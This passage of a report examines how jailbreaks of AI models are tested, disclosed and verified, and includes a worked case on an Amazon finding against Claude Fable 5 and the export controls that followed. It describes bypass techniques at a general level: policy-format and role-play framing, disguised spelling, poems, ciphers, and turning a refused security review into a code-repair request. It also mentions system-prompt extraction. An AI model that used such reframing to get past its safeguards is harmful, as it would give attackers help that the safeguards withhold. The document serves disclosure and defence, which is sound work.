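A matched experiment could separate the effects of policy format, role play and disguised spelling. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight versions of the attack. A tester would run each version several times on the same new requests, and add a control that keeps the policy format but permits refusals. If the format is the cause, removing it should sharply reduce the success rate, while removing either of the other two should make much less difference.

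Even a clear result would show only that the format matters. To test the claim about training data, researchers would have to train two versions of an open-weight model that differ only in how they learn from policy documents. They could also add training examples in which the model refuses harmful requests written in policy format. If a modest number of these stopped the attack in formats the training didn't include, and the model still handled harmless configuration files normally, the flaw would be a gap in the training's coverage and fairly easy to patch.

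The report also doesn't identify which layer of protection failed. Its table lists Microsoft Copilot, a finished product, alongside open-weight Llama models, without showing which classifiers were on. A "yes" for Copilot means the attack got past whatever protections Microsoft had around the model at the time, while a "yes" for a Llama model may mean only that the model didn't refuse.

McCauley and colleagues also say that models are "incapable of truly self-monitoring for dangerous content" and that customers need additional tools such as HiddenLayer's own. Zhao and colleagues' results contradict the first claim, because a detector built from the models' own activations flagged every successful template jailbreak on both Llama models. The case for additional tools is stronger. FAR.AI's search, which also used fictional settings and encoded text, failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but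 their outer safeguards were in place, so the models themselves could still have the weakness that HiddenLayer proposed.

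## Disclosing a jailbreak finding

A tester who finds a jailbreak can rarely tell which layer failed or why, but the developer often can. The developer also needs to hear about the jailbreak before attackers do. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the people who can fix it and agrees with them when and how to publish. Software companies have worked this way for decades, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a process for it. AI developers have adopted parts of this practice, but it is harder to follow for jailbreaks because of how they differ from software bugs.

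### How jailbreaks differ from software bugs

Blocking a jailbreak may stop only one version of it, whereas correcting a faulty line of code usually removes the bug. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for this by letting the company raise a jailbreak's rating if nobody can fix it soon.

Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both have an interest in the matter, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But their reply is persuasive, because a new classifier may stop a technique within days even if the gap in the model's training takes years to close.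 The developer needs examples for either repair.

A new jailbreak may also work on many companies' models, and somebody has to try it on each model to learn whether that model is vulnerable. Software has a similar problem when many products share a faulty component, but a vendor can look up whether its product contains that component.

Publishing a jailbreak helps attackers sooner than publishing a software bug, because turning a bug's description into a working attack often takes skill, while anyone can paste a prompt. FAR.AI did much the same when it broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak from social media.

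When the provider of a hosted model updates its service, every user gets the fix at once, whereas people may take months to install a software patch, which gives attackers time to study it. Publishing a jailbreak after a fix is therefore safer for a hosted model than publishing a flaw after a patch is for ordinary software, provided the fix also stops close variants of the jailbreak.

### Preserving the evidence

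Before contacting anyone, the tester should save the exact prompts, the complete conversations with their dates, and the failed attempts, because the provider may change the system or close the account. The tester should keep these files in encrypted storage and separate the harmful replies from the description of the method, so that one can be shared without the other.

Sexual images of children are an exception. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *FLARE-AI* that possessing or submitting such material may be illegal, even as evidence of a flaw. Few reporting forms mention this. A tester who comes across such output should stop and follow the authorities' guidance instead of attaching it to a report.

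A usable report might contain the following, with invented details:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model name and exact version, reached through the developer's API from the UK on 3 March |
| Settings | Temperature 1, reasoning on, no system prompt |
| Attempts | 40 requests not used to develop the jailbreak, three tries each; 41 of 120 tries succeeded, on 26 of the 40 requests |
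| Grading rule | A reply counts if it gives specific, usable steps; two people read all the replies |
| Claimed breadth | Cyber requests only; biology not tried; worked on 3 of 5 requests to another company's model |
| Cause | Unknown; the tester could not tell whether an input classifier had read the requests |
| Publication | Nothing public yet; the tester hopes to publish a summary |

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts about what a flaw report should include. Developers told them that they need more than the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, an API or other companies' products. Most forms have a field for the model's name but either omit the other details or leave them to an open text box. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about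 to, since that affects how quickly they must act. Only two of the surveyed forms include this question.

The failed attempts matter because the developer will try to reproduce the result. A jailbreak that works on one try in ten will fail five times in a row 59% of the time, so a developer who knows only about the successes could easily dismiss a true report. Stanford CRFM's post *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a model's outputs state how often the undesirable output appears for relevant prompts. The post announces *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and colleagues that proposed a standard flaw report.

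Telling the developer that the cause is unknown is also useful, because a confident but wrong diagnosis may lead them to spend the first days fixing the wrong safety layer.

### Checking the scope and the legal terms

A tester should read the developer's terms before testing and again before submitting anything. Trying to draw harmful replies from a model generally violates its developer's usage policy. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who look for security flaws in good faith. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

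Safe-harbour proposals would extend legal protection to good-faith research on AI safety. In return, testers would have to avoid harming real users, respect privacy and give the developer time to act. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes and would gain business from the idea, argues that legal protection also needs better infrastructure, including bounties for safety flaws and a secure form that accepts anonymous reports. A company's promise of protection binds only that company, so a tester whose technique works on four companies' models needs a promise from each.

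Anthropic and OpenAI are the only leading developers with specific programmes for jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Their terms differ widely:

| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can take part | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 | Cyber | Anyone | Unpaid; no confidentiality agreement; finder may publish once the timing is coordinated and may tell other vendors |
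| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Paid; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Biological | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Paid; confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI's safety bug bounty | None as a general category | The public | Paid; covers harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information and account abuse |

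OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened to applicants in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first participant to find one prompt that got answers to all five of the company's biology questions without triggering moderation. Participants had to keep all prompts, replies, findings and communications confidential. OpenAI later replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 in the programme and still requires a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in an earlier bounty for universal jailbreaks of the classifiers it was testing on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

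ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI as saying that its public programme may reward flaws outside the listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition suits software bugs, but it could exclude a serious jailbreak because nobody knows how to fix it.

Most other companies offer less. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no reporting channel, while 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Jailbreaks were among the flaws vendors seldom accepted, at 27%. The study predates the open Fable 5 programme, but that programme covers only one model and does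 little to change the overall situation.

Before joining a bounty program, a tester should settle whether they can publish what they find. If they sign a confidentiality agreement and then disagree with the developer about how severe a finding is, they can't disclose it to anyone else.

### Deciding whom to notify

The finder should usually tell the affected model's developer first. If the technique works on several companies' models, Anthropic asks in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that the finder send each company a separate report. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the bounty agreements don't clearly permit a finder to tell a second company, so it is safer to notify every affected company before submitting the jailbreak to a confidential bounty.

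Reporting a flaw to several developers takes work. The forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed range from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. They built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool, so that a finder could fill in one form and send it to many recipients. It has six required fields and doesn't store reports centrally by default, which matters because a collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, at the tool's launch on 1 July, that the demonstration version delivered reports to only a few organisations.

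One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports of software flaws since 1988, helped vendors fix them and coordinated when to publish. The university says that reports from FLARE-AI enter CERT/CC's platform, VINCE, where experts review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. CERT/CC can also issue a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The catalogue entry would alert companies that build products on a vulnerable model and might otherwise never hear of the problem. Jailbreaks don't normally get CVE numbers, so a finder can't count on one.

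In July 2026, the US government set up its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) described as a system for receiving and patching cyber vulnerabilities faster than before. The law firm Steptoe lists Gold Eagle's planned tasks as scanning software for vulnerabilities, validating them and coordinating patches. These tasks cover software flaws, including those that AI models find, but not ways around a model's safeguards. CPO Magazine reports that Gold Eagle will use VINCE, the platform that receives FLARE-AI's reports, but sharing a platform doesn't make Gold Eagle responsible for jailbreaks. Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned whether Gold Eagle will fix the process gaps that recent incidents exposed even in handling software flaws.

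A single test can reveal flaws in both the model and other software. If a jailbroken model discovers a new flaw in a widely used program, the program's maintainers need to hear about the flaw and the model's developer needs to hear about the jailbreak. Sending the maintainers the jailbreak prompt would only spread it to people who can't fix the model.

### Reporting privately and agreeing a date

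Even a careful report may get no useful answer. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) received no meaningful feedback from Anthropic after the team wrote to its user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May. The team then emailed individual safety researchers whose addresses they found on Anthropic's papers. One replied, and the team sent that person a detailed report to circulate. The team also contacted OpenAI on 20 May through its form for reporting content, and OpenAI engaged with them within days.

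One report to each company can't establish which generally responds better, but it does show that the reporting route matters. It also shows that Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate their case, at least for jailbreaks less dangerous than those involving weapons, when they write that a finder outside the bounties has no safe way to report. Barton-Cooper had a worse experience in October 2025, when he sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. Google's in-product reporting also has serious limits. A user can mark a reply as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it, and Google doesn't confirm receiving the report.

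Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may ignore reports because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them. That is possible, but they give no case in which it happened, and developers would also fail to respond if they had too few staff or received too many poor reports.

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed, in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, adapting software disclosure to handle reports about AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that their advice covers Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, and draws on AISI's experience of judging Gray Swan's agent competition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies thought such programmes could improve AI safeguards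 as vulnerability disclosure has improved software. They also warned about the work of sorting the reports. A company that advertises an inbox but assigns nobody to read it may do harm, because people who report bypasses will wait for a fix that nobody is working on.

The finder and the developer should agree early about when to publish. In software, the finder traditionally waits a few months before publishing but may tell affected parties privately in the meantime. For a jailbreak, the date can't depend on a complete fix, because there may never be one. Under a better agreement, the finder would publish a summary on a firm date and release the technique only if a later test shows that the fix works. The agreement should also cover what happens if the jailbreak leaks or criminals start using it, since the public may then need an early warning.

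If the developer doesn't reply, the finder can bring in CERT/CC or a government testing institute and announce a date for publishing the summary. Publishing a working weapons jailbreak to punish a silent company would be wrong, because most of the people put at risk don't work for the company.

### Retesting the fix

Before publishing, the finder should test the repair with the original prompts, new versions that rely on the same idea, and harmless requests in the same style. If 20 new versions all fail, the success rate among similar versions could still be up to about 15%, by the rule of three. The finder should therefore report the number of tests and avoid saying "fixed", since a few tests can't show that the weakness is gone.

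Retesting from the finder's original account may distort the result. If the developer flagged that account after the first tests, it may now block requests that it would accept from other users. The developer can help by authorising a new account for the retest and by saying what it changed. If a classifier now blocks the prompt but the model would still answer it, the finder should describe the fix as a change to the classifier.

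### How much to publish

The finder has to choose how much of the technique to release, and when:

| Choice | What outsiders can check | What attackers learn | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The whole test, if the system hasn't changed | A technique that they can copy | The replies do little harm, or the fix has withstood new versions |
| Summary | The design and the counts, but not the prompts | The general idea | The idea is already public, but the exact wording would help attackers |
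| Staged release | The summary at first and the technique later | The idea first, the wording after a fix | The harm is serious and the developer can reduce it |
| Withholding | Almost nothing without outside help | At most that a jailbreak exists | The harm could be extreme and no reliable fix exists |

*ADVERSA* describes its jailbreaks only in summary. It names the general kinds of framing that worked but withholds the prompts, which other researchers can request. The author notified no vendor, reasoning that these kinds of framing were already well known. Withholding the prompts was sensible, but the reason for not notifying anyone is weak. A developer may know that a kind of jailbreak exists without knowing that it works on the current model, and telling them takes one email.

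Bisconti and colleagues withheld the 20 hand-written poems that produced their highest success rates. This probably did little to protect the public, because an attacker could ask a model to write similar verse, as the researchers did in their larger test.

Withholding the poems hurt other researchers more. They cannot tell whether the team chose these 20 poems because they worked, and they would need the five that served as models of style to replicate the larger test exactly. The team could have reduced the problem by publishing a few poems built on harmless requests, which would have shown the style without helping anyone build a weapon.

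Publishing evidence doesn't always settle a dispute. In June 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on sensitive cyber and chemistry topics, and posted screenshots. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic denied the posts proved a real jailbreak. Screenshots are poor evidence for either side. They can show alarming text, but they leave out the failed attempts and usually the model version and settings, and readers without expertise can't tell whether the chemistry is right.

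In July Pliny claimed a universal jailbreak and withheld it for a disclosure period. This was more responsible than posting it, but it left outsiders with even less to examine. If the developer changes its safeguards during that period and the prompt fails when it is later published, outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixed a real jailbreak or the prompt never worked. To keep the claim testable, someone has to check it before the developer changes the system, or the developer has to keep the old version available for testing.

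### Verifying a finding that stays secret

An independent checker can confirm a jailbreak without publishing it. The finder gives the technique to the checker, who chooses new requests, runs them on the recorded version of the model and grades the replies. The checker chooses the requests because the finder could otherwise supply only the few on which the technique happens to work. If the technique works on 18 of 20 randomly chosen requests, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 70% to 97%. The checker can publish that result with the subject area and the grading rule, and keep the prompts secret.

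The UK AI Security Institute is one candidate for this role. It has the expertise, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards. But that work is voluntary, which gives the institute a reason to avoid public quarrels with the companies. A checker that developers pay has a more obvious conflict of interest. In either case, it helps to agree before the test that the checker will publish the result, whatever it is.

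In private replication, the finder shares the material with selected researchers, who repeat the test themselves. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of failures in systems built on language models, describes a public set of files containing the protocol, cleaned-up prompts and scoring rules. The full transcripts are in a restricted set, which is shared with affected providers and, in confidence, with reviewers. Reviewers can then examine the evidence, but to repeat the experiment they also need access to the same model version and permission to send it harmful requests. Finders should also avoid choosing only sympathetic colleagues.

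The finder can also seal the record, so that nobody can quietly change it later. *Unvalidated Trust* offers reviewers and affected providers a cryptographic commitment to the restricted files. A standard way to make one uses a hash function *H*, which turns any file into a short, fixed-length string. The finder publishes

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*),

where *m* is the archive of prompts and results, *r* is a long random string and ‖ means that the two are joined together. The value *c* reveals nothing useful about the archive. Later the finder gives *m* and *r* to an auditor, who recomputes *c*. If even one character of the archive has changed, the result will almost certainly differ. The random string stops people from guessing a short prompt and hashing each guess until one matches.

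A seal published before the developer's fix proves that the archive existed by then. It doesn't prove that the prompts worked or that the replies are genuine, because somebody could seal an invented transcript. A finder could also seal ten archives and later reveal only the most impressive. Sealing all the attempts, including the failures, in one archive prevents this selection if the finder publishes only one seal. The seal is most useful with an independent checker, because it shows that the prompts released years later are the ones the checker tested.

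### What developers owe the finder

A finder who delays publication does the developer a favour, and the developer should make it worthwhile. At a minimum, it should provide a public channel that accepts jailbreaks, acknowledge each report, say whether it could reproduce the result, and give a date by which it will act. It should also protect good-faith testers from bans and lawsuits, and pass the report to other affected companies if the finder agrees. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered an agreement for sharing such information among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

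Researchers and developers often disagree about severity, because the company that built the safeguards usually grades the report. Gleave writes that developers dispute severity and set the timetable for fixes by themselves, even when dealing with FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies. He and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish their grading rules and allow appeals to an independent expert. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, but one of its rules could discourage reporters from keeping findings confidential. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for how easily attackers could obtain it, which can lower the finding's rating. The rule makes sense for estimating current danger, but a developer that used the same rating to set rewards would pay less for confidential findings.

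Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain mainly about confidentiality. They accept that an agreement should cover harmful replies and full prompts, but they want finders to be able to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or had reasonable time to do so. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They think outside pressure explains why Anthropic's terms are more open for cyber jailbreaks than for biological ones, since Anthropic started the cyber programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5.

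Danger may explain part of that difference, because a developer can't patch a leaked answer about a biological weapon. But it can't justify withholding that a jailbreak existed and has been fixed. A developer could publish the number of verified jailbreaks, their severity and how long they took to fix without teaching attackers much.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that, in the medium term, an independent clearinghouse handle the grading, notify vendors and publish these statistics. Longpre and colleagues have a similar idea, and were discussing a pilot of a "Disclosure Coordination Center" with partners, according to a Stanford news article by Myers. Both the center and FLARE-AI would need developers' cooperation to succeed.

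Secrecy about fixed jailbreaks also makes it harder to judge a safety architecture from outside. If one company forbids its testers to publish and another allows it, the second will have the longer public list of jailbreaks even if its safeguards are better. Anyone who compares the lists without knowing each company's publication rules could easily rank the companies in the wrong order.

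## A worked case: the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models because of a jailbreak report that the public could not read. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but disputed that it mattered. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, an expert Anthropic showed the report to, or unnamed officials, so the record is thin and partly one-sided.

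### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The fullest account of the next three days is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and received no objection. On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials to share its report. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, but Axios does not name them or report what they said.

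Officials then talked with Anthropic for hours early on Friday. One official said they tried and failed to get the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call in which the government told the company to take down both models within 90 minutes but gave no details of the threat. Both accounts could be accurate, but they leave it unclear how much Anthropic knew when it declined.

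The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's statement that evening. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the US and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

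Anthropic privately sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who founded Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic's posts of 12 and 30 June describe Amazon's report but don't reproduce it, and they cite no published government analysis, so neither the report nor any such analysis seems to have been public when the controls ended.

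| Part of the story | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Release, terms of the order, suspension and restoration | Anthropic's public posts, which match press reports |
| Amazon's call to officials, and the other companies' calls | Unnamed sources; Amazon declined to discuss details |
| The talks on 12 June | Unnamed sources on both sides |
| What Amazon tested and found | Anthropic, and Moussouris, who got her copy from Anthropic |
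| Why the government thought the finding dangerous | Remarks by unnamed officials |
| What CAISI, the government's AI testing body, thought of the safeguards | Anthropic's summary |

### What Amazon tested

According to Moussouris, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source software with vulnerabilities already listed in the public CVE catalogue, and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked for a security review of the code. They then asked the models to repair the code, and in several manual steps they turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

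Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris gives the number of prompts, code samples or failed attempts. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentions only "a small number" of vulnerabilities. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an attack success rate or a confidence interval. The evidence does establish that the bypass happened. Other people can probably repeat it, because Anthropic later measured how often a new classifier blocked the technique and must have run it many times to measure this.

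Fable 5 refused to work on the code under one description of the task but repaired the same code under another. If this held across many samples, it would be strong evidence that the safeguards relied too much on the stated purpose of a request and too little on what the answer contained. With only one or two samples, chance variation between runs could explain the difference.

A larger claim reached the White House. Axios's sources describe the report as showing access to parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. This claim about harm requires evidence that the output went beyond what attackers could get from other tools. It is unclear whether Amazon's researchers made this claim themselves or ever called the safety architecture weak.

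### The safety margin

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate users.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. On 30 June, Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then, including Amazon's, as minor.

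A large margin makes minor jailbreaks more common. Suppose a provider blocks 100 kinds of request, 40 dangerous and 60 harmless, and testers get past the block on 5% of each group. They will report five bypasses, two of them dangerous. If the provider then blocks another 100 harmless kinds and the failure rate stays the same, they will report ten bypasses, still only two of them dangerous. Anyone who counted bypasses would think the provider's safeguards had become worse.

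The margin is also a convenient excuse. A company whose safeguards fail can always say afterwards that it didn't really mind giving that particular answer. To prevent this, a developer can publish a list of what its safeguards should block before anyone tests them. Anthropic published its detailed list in early July, after the dispute, so the list is not an independent standard for what happened in June. Even so, not all of the Amazon finding fits comfortably within it:

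| Activity | Anthropic's category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing simple or already identified flaws | Benign | Allow |
| Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Developing exploits | High-risk dual use | Block |

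Anthropic says that Amazon's technique produced nothing in the third row. But it also reports that Fable 5 once produced code demonstrating an exploit, which seems to belong in the fourth row. Anthropic describes the whole finding as routine defensive work, yet its list of what it blocks includes the automatic generation of exploits.

One reasonable defence is that the same code can serve as a test or as the start of an attack, because a programmer checking a repair has to try to trigger the flaw. Moussouris describes the scripts as tests, and people assembled them partly by hand. Still, if Anthropic had the same rule in June, the safeguards probably failed once to block something it wanted blocked, even if the result was of little use to an attacker.

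### Whether weaker models could do the same

A jailbreak's capability gain is what it lets an attacker do beyond what is possible with the tools and models already available. To estimate it, Anthropic tried to reproduce Fable 5's results with weaker models. Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

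If that is right, an attacker gained nothing from Amazon's examples that he couldn't have got elsewhere. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris agrees that other frontier models would find the same bugs. But Anthropic was testing a claim about its own product while that product was off the market, and its post leaves out details that could matter: how many tries each model had and whether the prompts told the models where to look. Finding a flaw in a short file is much easier than finding the same flaw in a large program.

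A bigger limitation is the code that Amazon chose. Anthropic calls the vulnerabilities "relatively simple", and a test made of simple problems can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Anthropic also writes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it couldn't have exposed them on problems that don't need them. The comparison shows that these outputs gave attackers nothing new. It doesn't show what the same technique would have produced on a program with a subtle, undiscovered flaw, which is the case a government would worry about most.

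Testers could answer the question by collecting, say, 30 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, then using Amazon's technique to look for them with Fable 5 and its June safeguards. If Fable 5 found most of them, the jailbreak would have unlocked abilities that Anthropic meant to withhold. If it found none, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 10% on its success rate for flaws of this kind.

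### Breadth and cause

Amazon's technique exposed more than one flaw, so the result did not depend on a single lucky answer. There is no public evidence that anyone tried it on other offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware, and it isn't obvious that asking a model to repair code would work for those. For finding vulnerabilities, however, the technique could work on many programs, because an attacker can present almost any program as code in need of repair. Anthropic's word "narrow" therefore describes the range of tasks better than the range of targets. Later results don't settle how broadly the technique works, although Fable 5 held up in the July tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and attacks on cyber requests rarely succeeded in the AI4I study.

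Nobody has publicly shown a cause either. The input classifier may have passed the repair requests because Anthropic wanted it to allow ordinary debugging. The output classifier may have failed to detect an exploit written as a test. There may also be no classifier that can reliably separate attack from defence in this kind of work.

Moussouris leans towards the last explanation. She argues that nobody can remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes. This is plausible, since a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. If she is right, every capable coding model has the same problem, and the bypass is weak evidence about how well Anthropic designed its safeguards. Deciding between the explanations would require Anthropic to publish which classifiers ran on Amazon's requests and what results they returned.

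### The government, Amazon and their critics

The officials Axios quotes were worried mainly about the capabilities behind the safeguards. One said that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official added that models at or above that level would have to go through the administration to ensure that the government's national security apparatus was hardened enough.

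This argument is serious because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model. A gap in its safeguards therefore matters more than the same gap in a weaker model's. Anthropic also expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who had received a report of a bypass and calls from at least six companies, three days after the model became public, could reasonably have wanted a pause. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access, instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

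But the need to harden government systems is a reason to delay any model with such abilities, however good its safeguards are. That reason is independent of Amazon's report and doesn't make the report more convincing. The order was also a poor fit for the problem, because the controls applied only to foreign nationals and a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The controls also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only to trusted partners.

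Amazon's reasons are harder to judge. Its spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's counsel on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. This suggests that the government asked first, but Axios's sources say that Amazon initiated the contact. Amazon makes competing models, but it had also invested in Anthropic and sold access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from a suspension. Its alarm was probably sincere, but it could still have been wrong about the risk.

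Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report. She helped renegotiate the international export controls on "intrusion software", whose original 2013 wording accidentally covered defensive work such as incident response. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, by her account, issued the Fable 5 order. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. However, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she reported no tests of her own. Her conclusion would be more persuasive if a second reviewer, chosen by Amazon or the government, had also reached it.

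In an open letter, she and other security professionals asked the Secretary of Commerce to end the controls and reexamine the analysis behind them. The other signers had not read Amazon's report when they signed, so their letter is not evidence about what Amazon found, though it is informed testimony about what defenders lose when they can't use the model.

CAISI's opinion could be more important. Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested its safeguards from before and after the repair and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. But Anthropic reported this in a post on the day the controls ended, and it gave no methods or results for CAISI's tests.

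### The new classifier

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It doesn't give the number of tests. By the rule of three, about 300 attempts without a success would support an upper limit of 1% on the technique's success rate.

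Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post credits CAISI only with the general judgment that the safeguards are strong. The figure also applies to the specific technique in the report, so it provides little evidence about other ways of disguising the same request.

Anthropic acknowledges the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but again gives no rate. Even a small increase could affect many people. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests are attempts at misuse, and the classifier blocks 99 of them along with an extra 1% of the harmless requests. It would block about 10,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every misuse attempt it stopped.

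In June, Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The first claim looks too strong if the 99% figure is accurate. In July, she wrote that her warning about defence had come true and that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos. This criticism of Anthropic makes it less likely that her June review was merely a favour to the company. Resilient Cyber's writer triggered the classifiers while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

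When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. This makes blocking less disruptive for programmers, but it also limits how much the new classifier helps. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment today might get much the same results from Opus 4.8, unless its safeguards intervened. The new classifier is therefore useful mainly on harder problems, where Fable 5 would do better than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says Amazon's examples included none of these.

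### Pliny's claim

In the days after the launch, Pliny the Liberator also claimed a bypass, separate from Amazon's. Anthropic disputed the claim, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. According to VPNCentral, Pliny used several AI agents together and later posted what he described as Fable 5's internal system prompt. Resilient Cyber's article mentions look-alike characters and fictional stories among his methods. None of the accounts of the export-control order connects it with Pliny.

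The system prompt is a side issue. Anthropic has not confirmed that it is genuine and doesn't treat system prompt disclosures as a cybersecurity risk.

The replies that Pliny posted matter more. Anthropic denies that they prove a real jailbreak, which could mean that the replies were harmless, that they fell within the safety margin, or that Pliny got past one layer while the important ones held. Even if one of the first two is true, a jailbreak may still have occurred. In its 30 June post, Anthropic calls a bypass that reaches only the safety margin a minor jailbreak. To settle the dispute, an independent tester would have to run Pliny's method on new requests against the June version of Fable 5 and record which layers acted.

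### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

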